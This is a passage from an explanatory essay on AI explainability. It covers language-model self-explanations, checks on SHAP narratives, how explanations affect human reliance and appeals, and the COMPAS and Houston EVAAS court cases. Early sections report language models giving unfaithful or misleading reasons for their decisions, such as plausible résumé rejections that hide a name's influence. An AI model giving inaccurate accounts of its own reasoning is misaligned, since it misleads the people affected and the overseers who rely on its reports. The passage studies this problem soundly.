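A counterfactual explanation is easier to test than a general reason, because anyone with access to the model can make the change it describes and run the model again. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) describes a simple version of this test. The researchers ask a model to reverse the sentiment of a film review with as few edits as possible, then check whether the same model classifies the edited review as having the opposite sentiment.

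In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) found that language models are bad at identifying what would change their decisions. When asked for a change that would alter their decision, they usually proposed one that worked but was much larger than necessary. When asked for the smallest such change, they usually proposed one too small to work. In hiring, a model might tell a rejected applicant that ten more years of experience and a doctorate would have got her an interview, which is true but nearly useless. Asked for the smallest change, it might tell her that one more year would have been enough, when it would still have rejected her. An employer could catch the second mistake by running the model once more with the proposed change, and could look for a smaller change by trying several.

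Prose versions of SHAP values can also be checked against a table. In one test in *How good is my story?* (2024), an automatic check flagged 8 of 60 such narratives for putting features in the wrong order or reversing the direction of their effect. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a system that extracts each feature's value, direction and rank from the prose, compares them with the table, and sends any errors back for correction.

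*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) raises the possibility that language models reverse the direction of effects that seem counterintuitive more often for some groups than for others. In that study, the scoring model never received protected attributes such as race or gender, so any mention of them in the explanations came from the language model. A refused borrower could read that her age had counted against her when the lender's model had never received it. Checking the explanation against the table would catch this error, but not a badly chosen baseline or any other weakness of the SHAP values.

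### Training models to name their influences

Zhou and colleagues also tried to make the final statement more accurate. They had a model answer questions with and without a piece of supplied information to see whether the information changed the answer. They then corrected only the line in which the model named what it had relied on, and trained the model on the corrected responses. On the main test, the scores of four downloadable models rose from 49–80% to 85–90%.

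Training a model to acknowledge influences in its reasoning was not enough. One model trained that way scored 74% on its reasoning but only 50% on its final answer, no better than guessing. Even with the successful method, one model made mistakes in about one in six responses, and training only on users' suggestions made models worse at crediting other kinds of information.

Applying the method to hiring would take more work. Researchers can remove a user's suggested answer without changing the question, but an applicant's name doesn't suggest a particular answer, and its effect may be only a few extra rejections in a hundred. The developers would also have to decide in advance which influences to test. Karvonen and Marks neutralised race and gender inside the model, which aims to correct the decision rather than the explanation. For an applicant, that is surely better than being told truthfully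 that her race counted, though it protects her only against the influences someone has thought to remove.

### A plausible reason and the legal duty

American credit law requires reasons that accurately describe the factors a lender considered, and the European court requires an account of the procedure "actually applied". An explanation can be plausible without meeting either standard. Suppose a lender's model treated two applicants with the same debts as differently as Claude treated Williams and Baker. A letter giving the debts as the reason for refusal might be partly true, since the refused applicant might have got the loan with smaller debts. But if his name changed the outcome, the letter would leave out a reason that mattered.

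With a gap of 3 to 12 points, changing the name probably wouldn't change the decision for the great majority of applicants, and many of their letters may be accurate. But neither the applicant nor the lender can identify the inaccurate letters by reading them. To find them, the lender would have to change the stated factor and any others it suspects, run the model several times on each version, and keep the results.

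American employers generally have no comparable duty to give reasons, so disputes are more likely to concern the pattern of decisions. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells screening software, must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black, female and older applicants. Giving each rejected applicant a reasonable-sounding explanation would be a weak defense against such a claim, since Karvonen and Marks found equally reasonable explanations on both sides of a biased set of decisions.

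A safer way for a lender to produce readable letters is to leave the decision to a scorecard, take the principal reasons from its points, and use the language model only to phrase them. Someone can then check every sentence against the calculation before the letter goes out.

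## What explanations do to the people who read them

Checking every sentence of a refusal letter against the scorecard can show a lender that the letter is accurate, but not how it will affect the reader. A loan officer might read a model's reasons before deciding whether to follow its advice, and a refused applicant might read them before deciding whether to complain. Experiments suggest that explanations often make people more willing to accept a model's output, which is an improvement only if the output is right.

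### Pricing apartments with a visible model

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested the idea that people who can see how a model works are better at noticing when it goes wrong. It reports four experiments with 3,800 people recruited through a website that pays for small online tasks. Participants estimated the sale prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a model, a simple formula that added up amounts for features such as floor space. Some people saw the formula, while others saw only its result. The formula used two features for some people and eight for others, but both versions gave the same rounded prediction for nearly every apartment.

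The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about 250 of whom worked without a model. On ten ordinary apartments, people who could see the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what it would predict, but they followed it no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature formula. People with a model made better estimates than people without one, but worse estimates than the model alone, so they would have gained by following the model more closely.

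The researchers then showed everyone an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Both versions of the formula added $350,000 per bathroom and did not account for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so the predicted price was far too high. People who could see the formula could have worked this out from it, yet they stayed closer to the inflated price than people who could not see it. The gap, estimated from the test statistics, was about a fifth of a standard deviation (a common measure of how much answers vary). In a second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to typical US prices, it was about a third of a standard deviation.

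In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all the prices by themselves before they saw the model. The researchers measured how far each person then moved towards its prediction:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. Seeing the two-feature formula did not significantly change this measure. More importantly, people who saw a formula were now as good as anyone else at correcting the bad predictions.

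The researchers suspected that in the earlier experiments the formula's numbers had distracted people from the odd layout. They tested this on another 800 people, half of whom saw a warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the formula did worse than those who didn't, as before, by a little over a third of a standard deviation. With the warning, the difference disappeared for one unusual apartment and shrank enough for the other that it could be due to chance. Such a warning is easy to add, but somebody has to know in advance which cases are unusual.

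The visible formula did help the researchers find the model's weakness. They designed the three-bathroom apartment after seeing in the formula how much the model overvalued bathrooms. A bank might get the same benefit if its analysts studied an interpretable model before using it, but it should not assume that a loan officer with forty applications to get through will notice the same things.

### Good arguments for wrong answers

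Several studies found that people made better decisions when software explained its advice, but *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that the software in those studies was much better at the task than the people were. In one study, people working alone identified fake hotel reviews with 51.1% accuracy, the software with 87%, and people helped by the software with 74.6%. The easiest way for people to improve in that situation is to accept the software's advice more often, so the studies could not show whether explanations had helped people judge the advice or had merely persuaded them to take it.

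Bansal and colleagues chose tasks at which people and software were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people to decide whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions like those on the American law school admission test. Participants earned more for correct answers, and each version of each task had about 100 of them after screening. Those with the software's help saw its recommendation and how confident it was. Some also saw an explanation, which for reviews highlighted the most influential words.

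On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the software 84%. People who saw the software's recommendation and confidence level reached 89%. Those who also got an explanation reached 88%, which was not significantly different. Advice also helped on the other two tasks, and explanations again added no measurable improvement.

Those averages combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the law questions, an explanation of the recommended answer made people more accurate when the software was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The evidence about mistakes is limited, because the software got only eight of the 50 beer reviews and seven of the 20 law questions wrong. On the book reviews, explanations improved accuracy by 5% where the software was wrong, possibly because most people could see those mistakes themselves.

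The law questions deserve the most attention now that language models write reasons. The researchers found no automatic method that produced reasonable explanations, so one of them wrote a short supporting argument for each answer that might need one, including wrong answers. When the software recommended a wrong answer, participants read a competent argument for it. A language model can now write an equally competent argument for accepting or rejecting any job applicant, and the employee who reads it may be the person responsible for catching the model's mistakes.

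Bansal and colleagues also tried showing the argument for the second-best answer whenever the software was unsure. People then agreed with doubtful recommendations less often, but their decisions were not significantly more accurate. People's opinions of the explanations also did not predict how much the explanations helped. With this method, 53% of participants found the explanations of beer reviews useful when a researcher had chosen the highlights, compared with 38% when the software had, but the two groups were about equally accurate.

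### When checking is worth the trouble

Researchers use "over-reliance" to mean accepting wrong advice. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that it often results from a choice, in which people weigh the effort of engaging with a task and its explanation against the ease of accepting the answer. In five studies, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. How often they over-relied on it depended on the difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of following the explanation and the amount of money at stake.

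Suppose a loan officer loses a €1 bonus whenever she approves a wrong recommendation, and one recommendation in ten is wrong. Checking a recommendation then saves her 10 cents on average. If a check takes several minutes, she probably won't bother, and an explanation that takes as long to read won't change her mind. If the explanation cuts the check to a few seconds, she has a reason to do it. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that some earlier experiments found no benefit partly because their explanations hadn't made checking easy enough. The apartment study fits this account well, because it paid participants a flat fee regardless of how accurate their estimates were. The study of reviews and law questions fits less well, because its participants lost money by accepting wrong answers and many accepted them anyway.

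Fok and Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that an explanation helps its reader mainly when it lets them verify the recommendation. Anyone can check a route drawn through a maze by tracing it to the exit. A list of influential features usually doesn't allow that kind of check. A loan officer who learns that two defaults added 1.0 to an applicant's risk score knows where the score came from, but is no closer to knowing whether the applicant will repay. If the explanation also linked to the two default records, she could see within seconds that the date of birth on them didn't match the applicant's.

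An explanation's effect also depends on its type. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), explanations that highlighted features lowered people's accuracy when the AI was wrong, but those that showed similar examples did not. This may be because readers can compare an example with their own judgement, while a highlighted feature mostly directs their attention.

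These findings matter for laws that rely on human review. Colorado's new statute requires that reviewers have access to the principal factors behind a system's output. A reviewer who starts with those factors may be more inclined to confirm the output, in which case her review would add little independent judgment. She would probably do better to read the application and write down her own view first, as people did in the third apartment experiment, and then look at the system's factors and the records behind them.

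### Overriding an unfair recommendation

In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024) tested whether explanations help people spot discrimination by software that predicted people's occupations from short biographies. The explanations showed the features behind each prediction. They affected how fair participants thought the software was, and these views were related to how often participants followed its recommendations. But the explanations did not enable participants to tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones.

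People were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override a recommendation when the explanation highlighted gender than when it highlighted something relevant to the task, according to *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a University of Texas summary by Gallaga. They suspected bias, but these overrides were no more accurate than the others. A model can use a gendered word and still predict the occupation correctly, and the explanation did not show which predictions were wrong.

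When an explanation looked relevant to the task, the way people relied on the software reinforced errors that matched gender stereotypes. Schoeffer and colleagues conclude that such explanations do not reliably make outcomes fairer. This is a serious problem for anyone relying on recruiters to catch bias, because biased decisions often come with respectable reasons. In the résumé experiment, for example, a recruiter who read only Claude's reasons for rejecting "Todd Baker" would probably have seen nothing wrong with them.

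### An unfavourable court ruling

A decision-subject usually knows her own circumstances better than the official does and has a strong reason to check the decision, so she may not react to explanations as a paid assistant does. *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a ResponseSource press release of 10 November 2026, describes an experiment by University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin that deals directly with the decision-subject's position.

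In one study, researchers asked 859 adults in the United Kingdom to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group read an explanation of how the AI worked, a second learned how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation. Participants then answered questions on seven-point scales.

| Average answer | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
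| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional confidence in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

The differences are substantial, but we cannot compare them with the effects in the apartment experiments without knowing how much the answers varied. The title of the press release slightly overstates the result. If 4 is the midpoint of the scale, people who got an explanation were close to neutral about whether the process was reliable, but still lacked emotional confidence in it and leaned towards an appeal.

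In the study, an explanation of how the AI worked lowered the intention to appeal by 0.80 points, and an explanation of how the AI had reached its recommendation lowered it by 0.93. A general account of a system may give a losing party some reason to think that the system seldom errs, but it cannot show whether the system erred in her case. Most of the effect therefore seems not to depend on information about the ruling itself.

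The researchers think explanations build trust by making the process seem fair and, above all, by making people feel respected. Feeling respected accounted for 61% to 72% of the relationship between explanations and trust. That figure is weaker evidence than the averages in the table, because the researchers varied the explanations but only asked people how respected they felt. Someone who trusted the court for another reason might have reported feeling more respected.

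Researchers could test the role of respect by sending a fourth group a courteous letter of the same length that contained no information about the AI or the case. If this letter reduced the intention to appeal as much as the real explanations did, their content was probably not the cause. That would be a problem for the argument that dignity requires decision-makers to give people reasons. It is encouraging that people see an explanation as a sign of respect, but if a polite letter without reasons produces the same feeling, a court or company could leave people satisfied that they had received the reasons they were owed when they had not.

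### Feeling fairly treated

Other studies of perceived fairness give some hope that people do respond to what an explanation contains. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review of the research, describes an experiment in which people thought a division fairer when explanations helped them see that it was equal, and less fair when explanations revealed that it was uneven. Informative explanations should have this effect, including reducing support for a decision-maker when they reveal a fault in its decisions.

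The review's other findings are mixed. Explanations raised perceived fairness in a study of news recommendations. In another experiment, people who saw several styles of explanation rated decisions as less fair when the explanation described similar cases than when it said what would have had to change for a different result. If comparisons with similar cases also help people catch an AI's mistakes, an organisation that chose explanations by how fair they made its decisions seem might drop the more useful kind.

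People who understand an explanation may also not consider the procedure fair. *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making* (2021) reports a small pilot in which people who considered the procedure fair also tended to consider the decision-maker trustworthy, with a correlation of 0.78 (the maximum is 1). The correlation between considering the procedure fair and finding the explanation understandable was only 0.23, which could be due to chance. People who knew more about AI also gave higher ratings for fairness and trust, so results from tests on computer science students may not apply to people claiming welfare payments.

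The outcome of a decision probably affects people's reactions more than how it is explained. Pfeuffer, a psychologist at the Catholic University of Eichstätt-Ingolstadt, worked on an online experiment in which 929 people judged AI systems that allocated resources. The experiment varied how transparent the systems were and whether the outcome was favourable. A favourable outcome was the strongest predictor of perceived fairness and trust. The Dublin researchers avoided this complication by giving every participant an unfavourable outcome.

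An explanation is only one way to make a procedure seem fairer. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia examined why people consider human judges fairer than AI judges, and found that a hearing can offset part of the difference. A hearing may also serve a losing party better than a letter of reasons, because she can tell the court something it does not know before it decides.

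### Whether fewer appeals are a good thing

An appeal against a correct ruling costs the losing party money, causes them months of worry, and takes up time that the court could spend on someone else. Everyone benefits if an explanation convinces them that such a ruling was right. But if it convinces them that a wrong ruling was right, an error that they might have corrected will stand. The fall in the intention to appeal could reflect either effect.

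Suppose a court makes 1,000 rulings with the help of AI, of which 100 are wrong, and that 600 of the losing parties appeal when they get no explanation. The court then starts to send explanations, and appeals drop to 480. Here are two of the ways in which that could happen:

| | Appeals against the 100 wrong rulings | Appeals against the 900 right rulings | Total | Share of appeals that deserve to succeed |
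|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60 | 540 | 600 | 10% |
| Explanations that expose errors | 80 | 400 | 480 | 17% |
| Explanations that only reassure | 30 | 450 | 480 | 6% |

In the second row, 20 more people challenge a wrong ruling and 140 fewer challenge a right one. In the third row, half of the wronged parties who would have appealed don't, because of the explanations. A researcher who knew only the totals would report the same success in both cases. Bansal and colleagues could detect opposite effects that canceled out in their average because they knew which of the software's recommendations were wrong. Researchers running an experiment on appeals likewise need to know which rulings were wrong.

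Researchers could test whether explanations help people spot mistaken rulings by planting errors. They might give each participant a short case file, so that she knew the facts as a real party would, and then a ruling that was either sound or based on a mistake, such as counting a debt that the file shows she had repaid. Some participants would get no explanation, some an empty one, and the rest a real one, which would mention the debt for only some of them. This last variation matters because an accurate explanation can leave out the detail that would expose the mistake. In any case, common methods of explanation seldom prove that a decision was wrong.

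A study should do more than ask participants whether they would appeal. Participants should have to pay a small fee to appeal, get a larger sum if they succeed, and write down their grounds. An independent lawyer who did not know which explanation they had received could then judge whether those grounds justified a reversal. This would separate the abilities to notice that something is wrong, say what it is, and prove it, which a single question about appeals mixes together. It would also test Grote and Paulo's claim that laypeople cannot put explanations to real use.

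*Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita Semperena, Draws and colleagues, 2023) treats explanations, human oversight and contestability as separate influences on how fair a decision seems. A study of appeals should also separate them, because a letter that both explains a decision and tells its reader how to challenge it might leave the number of appeals unchanged if the explanation discourages some people and the instructions encourage others.

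Such an experiment would need roughly 3,100 people, more than three times as many as took part in the Dublin study. They would be divided equally among four groups (right or wrong rulings, with or without an explanation). This estimate assumes that about half of the participants would normally appeal, and that the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a difference of ten percentage points between the effect of explanations on wrong rulings and their effect on right ones. Each further type of explanation would require more participants.

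### Imagined rulings and real ones

Even a large experiment of this kind would leave out much of what decides whether people appeal. Participants who imagine losing a case have no deadline, no lawyer's bill and no landlord waiting for the outcome. They may overestimate how readily they would fight, or be less suspicious of a court that has taken nothing from them. They also have no private knowledge to check the ruling against unless the researchers supply it. A real loan applicant might read the word "defaults" in an explanation and know at once that she has never had one. Helping people recognize such errors is one of the most useful things an explanation can do, but a participant who has only imagined being refused a loan cannot recognize them in this way.

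The studies of assistants have a similar weakness. The people who priced apartments were not estate agents, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues caution that results might differ with experts, other models or other fields. A loan officer knows her trade, sees thousands of cases and may lose her job over a bad mistake, all of which could make her better at resisting a wrong recommendation. But she also has targets to meet, and may find it safer to follow the software into a mistake than to make one on her own.

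*The Importance of Perceived Procedural Justice Among Defendants With a Non-Western Background* reports on 189 defendants in Dutch criminal cases, though it did not involve AI. Those who felt more fairly treated at their hearings trusted judges more and had less intention of protesting against the outcome. The second relationship was fairly strong, as a rise of one standard deviation in perceived fairness went with a fall of 0.45 standard deviations in the intention to protest. This real-world result supports the Dublin finding that people who feel fairly treated are more reluctant to appeal. But the study did not randomly assign defendants to fair and unfair hearings, and someone whose judge listened carefully may also have received a sounder verdict and had less to protest about.

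The Nuffield Foundation's review *AI and justice* (July 2026) looked for studies of people whose own legal matter had gone through an AI-assisted process in the UK justice system, and found none. The evaluations it did find concentrated on the people operating the systems, and relied on their own estimates of time saved and their satisfaction with the output.

A court that already uses AI could begin to fill that gap with its ordinary records. It could give every losing party one of two kinds of explanation, chosen at random, and count how many appeals were filed and how many succeeded. If one kind led to fewer appeals but at least as many reversals, it probably discouraged hopeless appeals. If reversals fell along with appeals, the court would have reason to suspect that people were accepting its mistakes because of the explanations.

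## Secret scores in court

Some people have gone to court because a program's owner would not show them how the program had scored them. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a judge to consider a secret risk score when sentencing a man to prison. A year later a federal judge in Texas let teachers take their school district to trial for using secret scores to remove them from their jobs.

### What Eric Loomis saw

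Prosecutors in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, said that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report on Loomis's background that included an assessment by COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes.

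COMPAS has assessed more than a million offenders since 1998, according to Dartmouth College's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). Northpointe, which now trades as equivant, developed it. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* describes a questionnaire of 137 items, including whether a defendant's parents ever went to jail. COMPAS gives scores from 1 to 10 and labels scores of 8 or above as high.

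According to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Loomis saw a bar chart of his risk scores, which were high for offending before trial, reoffending in general and reoffending violently. He also saw 21 questions about his record and the answers on file, which included 12 earlier arrests and at least five returns to custody while on parole.

Northpointe treated the rest as a trade secret, so Loomis could not find out how much his 12 arrests had counted or how COMPAS had turned his answers into scores. He and the state even disagreed about how it used gender. Loomis believed that COMPAS treated being male as a risk factor, while the state believed that it assessed men and women the same way and then compared each person with others of the same sex.

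The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history under supervision and the risk assessment. Loomis received six years in prison and five under supervision. He argued that this violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure before the state takes away someone's life, liberty or property. Due process includes the right to be sentenced on accurate information, and Loomis said he could not check the accuracy of a secret calculation.

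### Why the court allowed the score

The court ruled against Loomis, and no justice dissented. It reasoned that he could check the 21 answers and could use other facts to argue that the scores were wrong. He and the judge had also seen the same report, and the judge had said at a later hearing that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS.

Checking the answers would have protected Loomis against a mistake in his record, but he objected to how the answers were turned into a score. The chance to argue from other facts was less useful than it sounds. If he had told the judge that he now had a steady job, neither of them could have known whether the score already took employment into account, so the judge could not have known how far to adjust it. The judge's later statement is a better reason for upholding the sentence, but it shows only that an error in the score would have done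 no harm in this case, not that Loomis could have found one.

The court did restrict the use of such scores. Judges may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and a score may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely live in the community. Judges must also give independent reasons for the sentence. Any background report with a COMPAS assessment must warn them that:

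- the developer has kept the weighting of factors and the calculation of scores secret;
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals;
- some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk;
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin;
- Northpointe designed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

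These warnings give a judge good reasons to distrust a score but no way to correct it. A judge who learns that a score of 8 may be too high still doesn't know whether to read it as a 7 or a 3. Chief Justice Roggensack wrote separately that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it, though it would be hard for anyone, including the judge, to verify which the judge had done. Justice Abrahamson acknowledged the difficulty more openly, writing that the justices had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and got few answers. The court had earlier refused to accept a brief from Northpointe.

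### How Houston scored its teachers

From 2011 to 2015 the Houston Independent School District rated many of its teachers with EVAAS, a program from the software company SAS. EVAAS is a value-added model, meaning that it tries to estimate how much a teacher contributed to students' progress in standardised tests. Judge Stephen Smith outlined the method in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017). The program compares the average growth in the test scores of a teacher's students with the statewide average for the same grade or course. It then divides the result by its standard error, a measure of how uncertain the estimate is:

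Teacher Gain Index = value-added score / standard error

Suppose a teacher's students gained 3 points less than the state average. With a standard error of 1.6, her index is −3 / 1.6 = −1.9, and the district rates her "below" average. With a standard error of 1.4, it is −2.1, under the cut-off of −2, so her rating drops to "well below". The teachers' expert pointed out that there is no meaningful difference between −1.99 and −2.01, although they lead to different ratings.

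The division is easy, but the value-added score comes from many layers of calculation that SAS kept secret even from the district. Teachers got a general description of the method, a guide to reading their results and a list of the students linked to them, but not the equations or the code. They also lacked most of the test scores, since the calculation used the scores of their past students and of the students across Texas with whom EVAAS compared them. The teachers' expert had far more access to the code than any teacher but still could not reproduce the scores.

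The district did not audit the scores either. It told teachers that it could not recalculate one teacher's score on its own after finding a mistake, because it would have to pay SAS to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which might change everyone else's results. A teacher's score could therefore be wrong because of an error in a colleague's data, which she had no right to see.

For two years, student performance made up half of a teacher's appraisal, and the district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

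### A ruling about checking the sum

The teachers relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs after a laboratory found traces of cocaine in their urine. The samples had since been destroyed. A federal appeals court held that the controllers should have had the chance to test the samples themselves, and that a description of the laboratory's methods was not enough. Judge Smith applied the same principle to EVAAS. Without a way to verify their scores, teachers could lose their jobs because of a mistake that nobody would find.

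The district objected that due process did not entitle teachers to put SAS out of business by publishing its secrets. Judge Smith replied that SAS could keep its secrets, but that a public body could not use them to justify violating its employees' rights. If the algorithm had to stay secret, the judge said, the proper remedy was to overturn the policy.

The court ruled before trial, so it did not finally decide that the district had broken the law. It also rejected the teachers' other claims, including that EVAAS was an irrational way to judge them. The Constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools", and one of the teachers' own experts had accepted that the scores were correlated with teachers' effect on test results. The teachers could therefore go to trial over whether they could check the calculation of their scores, but not over whether using EVAAS was rational.

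The district ended its contract with SAS in 2016 and settled the case without a trial in October 2017, American School & University reported in *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method*. The American Federation of Teachers said the settlement in practice ended dismissals over value-added scores in Houston, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

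### Inputs, reasons and recomputation

The two courts disagreed less than their results suggest, because the scores had different roles in the decisions. Judge Smith noted in a footnote that the score had not determined the outcome in Loomis's case. Houston had also argued that a score was only one factor, which a hearing officer could ignore, but Smith found this unbelievable because official policy was to remove teachers with low scores. The teachers also wanted to stop a practice, whereas Loomis wanted to undo a single sentence that the trial judge would have imposed without the score.

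That distinction is coherent, but it gave the teachers more protection for their jobs than Loomis got for six years of his liberty. It also gives public bodies a reason to describe every secret score as one factor among several, however much weight the score carries in practice.

The cases also show that a person can receive three quite different kinds of information about a score.

| What the person gets | Mistakes it can reveal | Mistakes it can miss |
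|---|---|---|
| The inputs | A false fact on file | A wrong weight or a fault in the program |
| The main reasons | An irrelevant or unlawful factor | A fault in how the program combined the factors |
| The means to recompute the score | A fault in the data, the formula or the program | A bad rule that the program applied correctly |

Loomis had many of the inputs to his score but little information about the reasons for it, because Northpointe said in its guide only that the scores depended largely on criminal history. The Houston teachers had no useful detail about either. If a programming error had made COMPAS read Loomis's 12 arrests as 21, his list of inputs would still have shown 12, and a letter naming "number of arrests" as the main reason for his score would have been true. He could have discovered the error only by calculating the score independently.

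Letting people test a model on altered data, as Huang and Grote propose, would not fully replace recomputing the score independently. It would have been useful for Loomis to see how his score changed when he entered "female", but he would have been using Northpointe's own program, and a faulty program usually repeats its mistakes. The European rulings on credit scores don't guarantee recomputation either, because a company may keep its formula secret.

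### Whether the secrecy bought accuracy

A state might defend a secret score if it predicted crime much better than anything it could publish. Dressel and Farid (2018) tested this for COMPAS in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*. They recruited 400 people online and gave each short descriptions of 50 defendants from Broward County, Florida. The descriptions covered seven facts, including age, sex and criminal record. Participants predicted whether each defendant would reoffend within two years.

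When Dressel and Farid pooled the answers, so that about 20 people voted on each of 1,000 defendants, the group was right 67% of the time. COMPAS was right 65.2% of the time, which was not significantly different. Both figures are modest, since someone who predicted that none of these defendants would reoffend would have been right about 52% of the time.

Dressel and Farid also built simple formulas, which matter more for the question of secrecy. One using the same seven facts was 66.6% accurate, against 65.4% for COMPAS in that comparison, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?*. Another using only age and number of previous convictions did almost exactly as well as COMPAS.

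Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues objected in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid* that the experiment made the task too easy for people. It picked out the relevant facts for them and told them after every answer whether they were right, feedback that a judge never gets. Holsinger and colleagues also noted that COMPAS beat the average individual, who was right about 62% of the time.

In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) confirmed that these conditions matter. They got nearly the same result as Dressel and Farid when they copied the original set-up. But when they asked about violent crime, for which only 11% of defendants were rearrested, COMPAS was right 89% of the time and people who got no feedback only 60%. (Predicting that nobody would be rearrested would also have been right 89% of the time.) For another group of offenders, described in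 more detail, the half that people rated riskiest included 58% of those who went back to prison, while the half that an established risk questionnaire rated riskiest included 74%.

These results are good evidence against leaving predictions to unaided judgement, but they don't support secrecy. Lin and colleagues also fitted a standard statistical formula, which a court could publish in full, to each dataset. It matched COMPAS on violent crime and identified 80% of the returning prisoners, compared with 74% for the questionnaire.

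In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant replied that the 137 questions mostly concern offenders' needs, and that the risk score has only six inputs. It also suspected that Dressel and Farid had tested their two-fact formula on the data they used to build it, which can exaggerate accuracy. That concern is fair in general, though a formula with two facts can memorise little of its data. If equivant is right about the six inputs, it damages its own position, because COMPAS was never too complicated to explain to Loomis. It is also unclear how many of the 21 answers he checked affected his score at all.

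### Three rules instead of a secret

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin distinguishes models that are too complicated for anyone to follow from models that are secret. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) puts COMPAS in the second group, because its documentation suggests that the model would be interpretable if equivant published it. She argues that organisations should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions from the start, instead of adding explanations to models that nobody can inspect.

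Rudin's main example is a model that a program called CORELS produced from the Broward County data. It predicts an arrest within two years if a person

1. is 18 to 20 years old and male, or
2. is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, or
3. has more than three prior offences.

It predicts no arrest for anyone else. Its error rates are similar to those of COMPAS on the same data. To find the rules, CORELS searches for the list that minimises

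share of past cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, an extra rule must lower the error rate by at least one percentage point to be included. Loomis, with 12 arrests, would probably have fallen under the third rule, so this model might well have counted against him too. But he would have known why, and the judge would have seen that the model left out factors such as a new job or the seriousness of the latest crime.

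Secrecy also leads outsiders to guess at reasons. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica fitted its own formula to COMPAS scores and concluded that they depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race, so a formula can imitate the scores well and still give a false account of them. (This leaves untouched ProPublica's separate finding, which Northpointe disputes, that Black defendants who did not reoffend were more likely to have been rated high-risk.)

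Rudin also argues that long questionnaires are prone to typing errors. With 130 answers and a 1% chance of error in each, the probability of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or 73%. If only six answers affect the risk score, as equivant's reply implies, the probability of a mistake that affects the score is about 6%. The argument is therefore much weaker against COMPAS than it looks, but Rudin could hardly have known that while the formula was secret.

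Companies have little reason to sell a three-rule model that anyone can copy. Rudin therefore suggests banning opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A milder version would require organisations to report how well interpretable models perform on the same task. That seems the better place to start, because regulators would need this evidence to enforce a ban.

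### When simple models keep up

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, distinguishes noisy problems, where simple models can match complex ones, from other problems, where they may not. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair, so a large neural network can keep improving at recognising chairs. But two people with identical records may behave differently after release, so any model that predicts behaviour from those records soon reaches a limit on its accuracy.

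Predictive multiplicity explains why simple models tend to do well near that limit. When the outcome is noisy, many models are about equally accurate, and a large enough set of them is likely to include some simple ones. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows how noisier data lead to larger sets of good models, and reports that these sets are often large in criminal justice and lending. Having so many good models to choose from makes an individual refusal look arbitrary, and it also makes the use of an opaque model harder to excuse.

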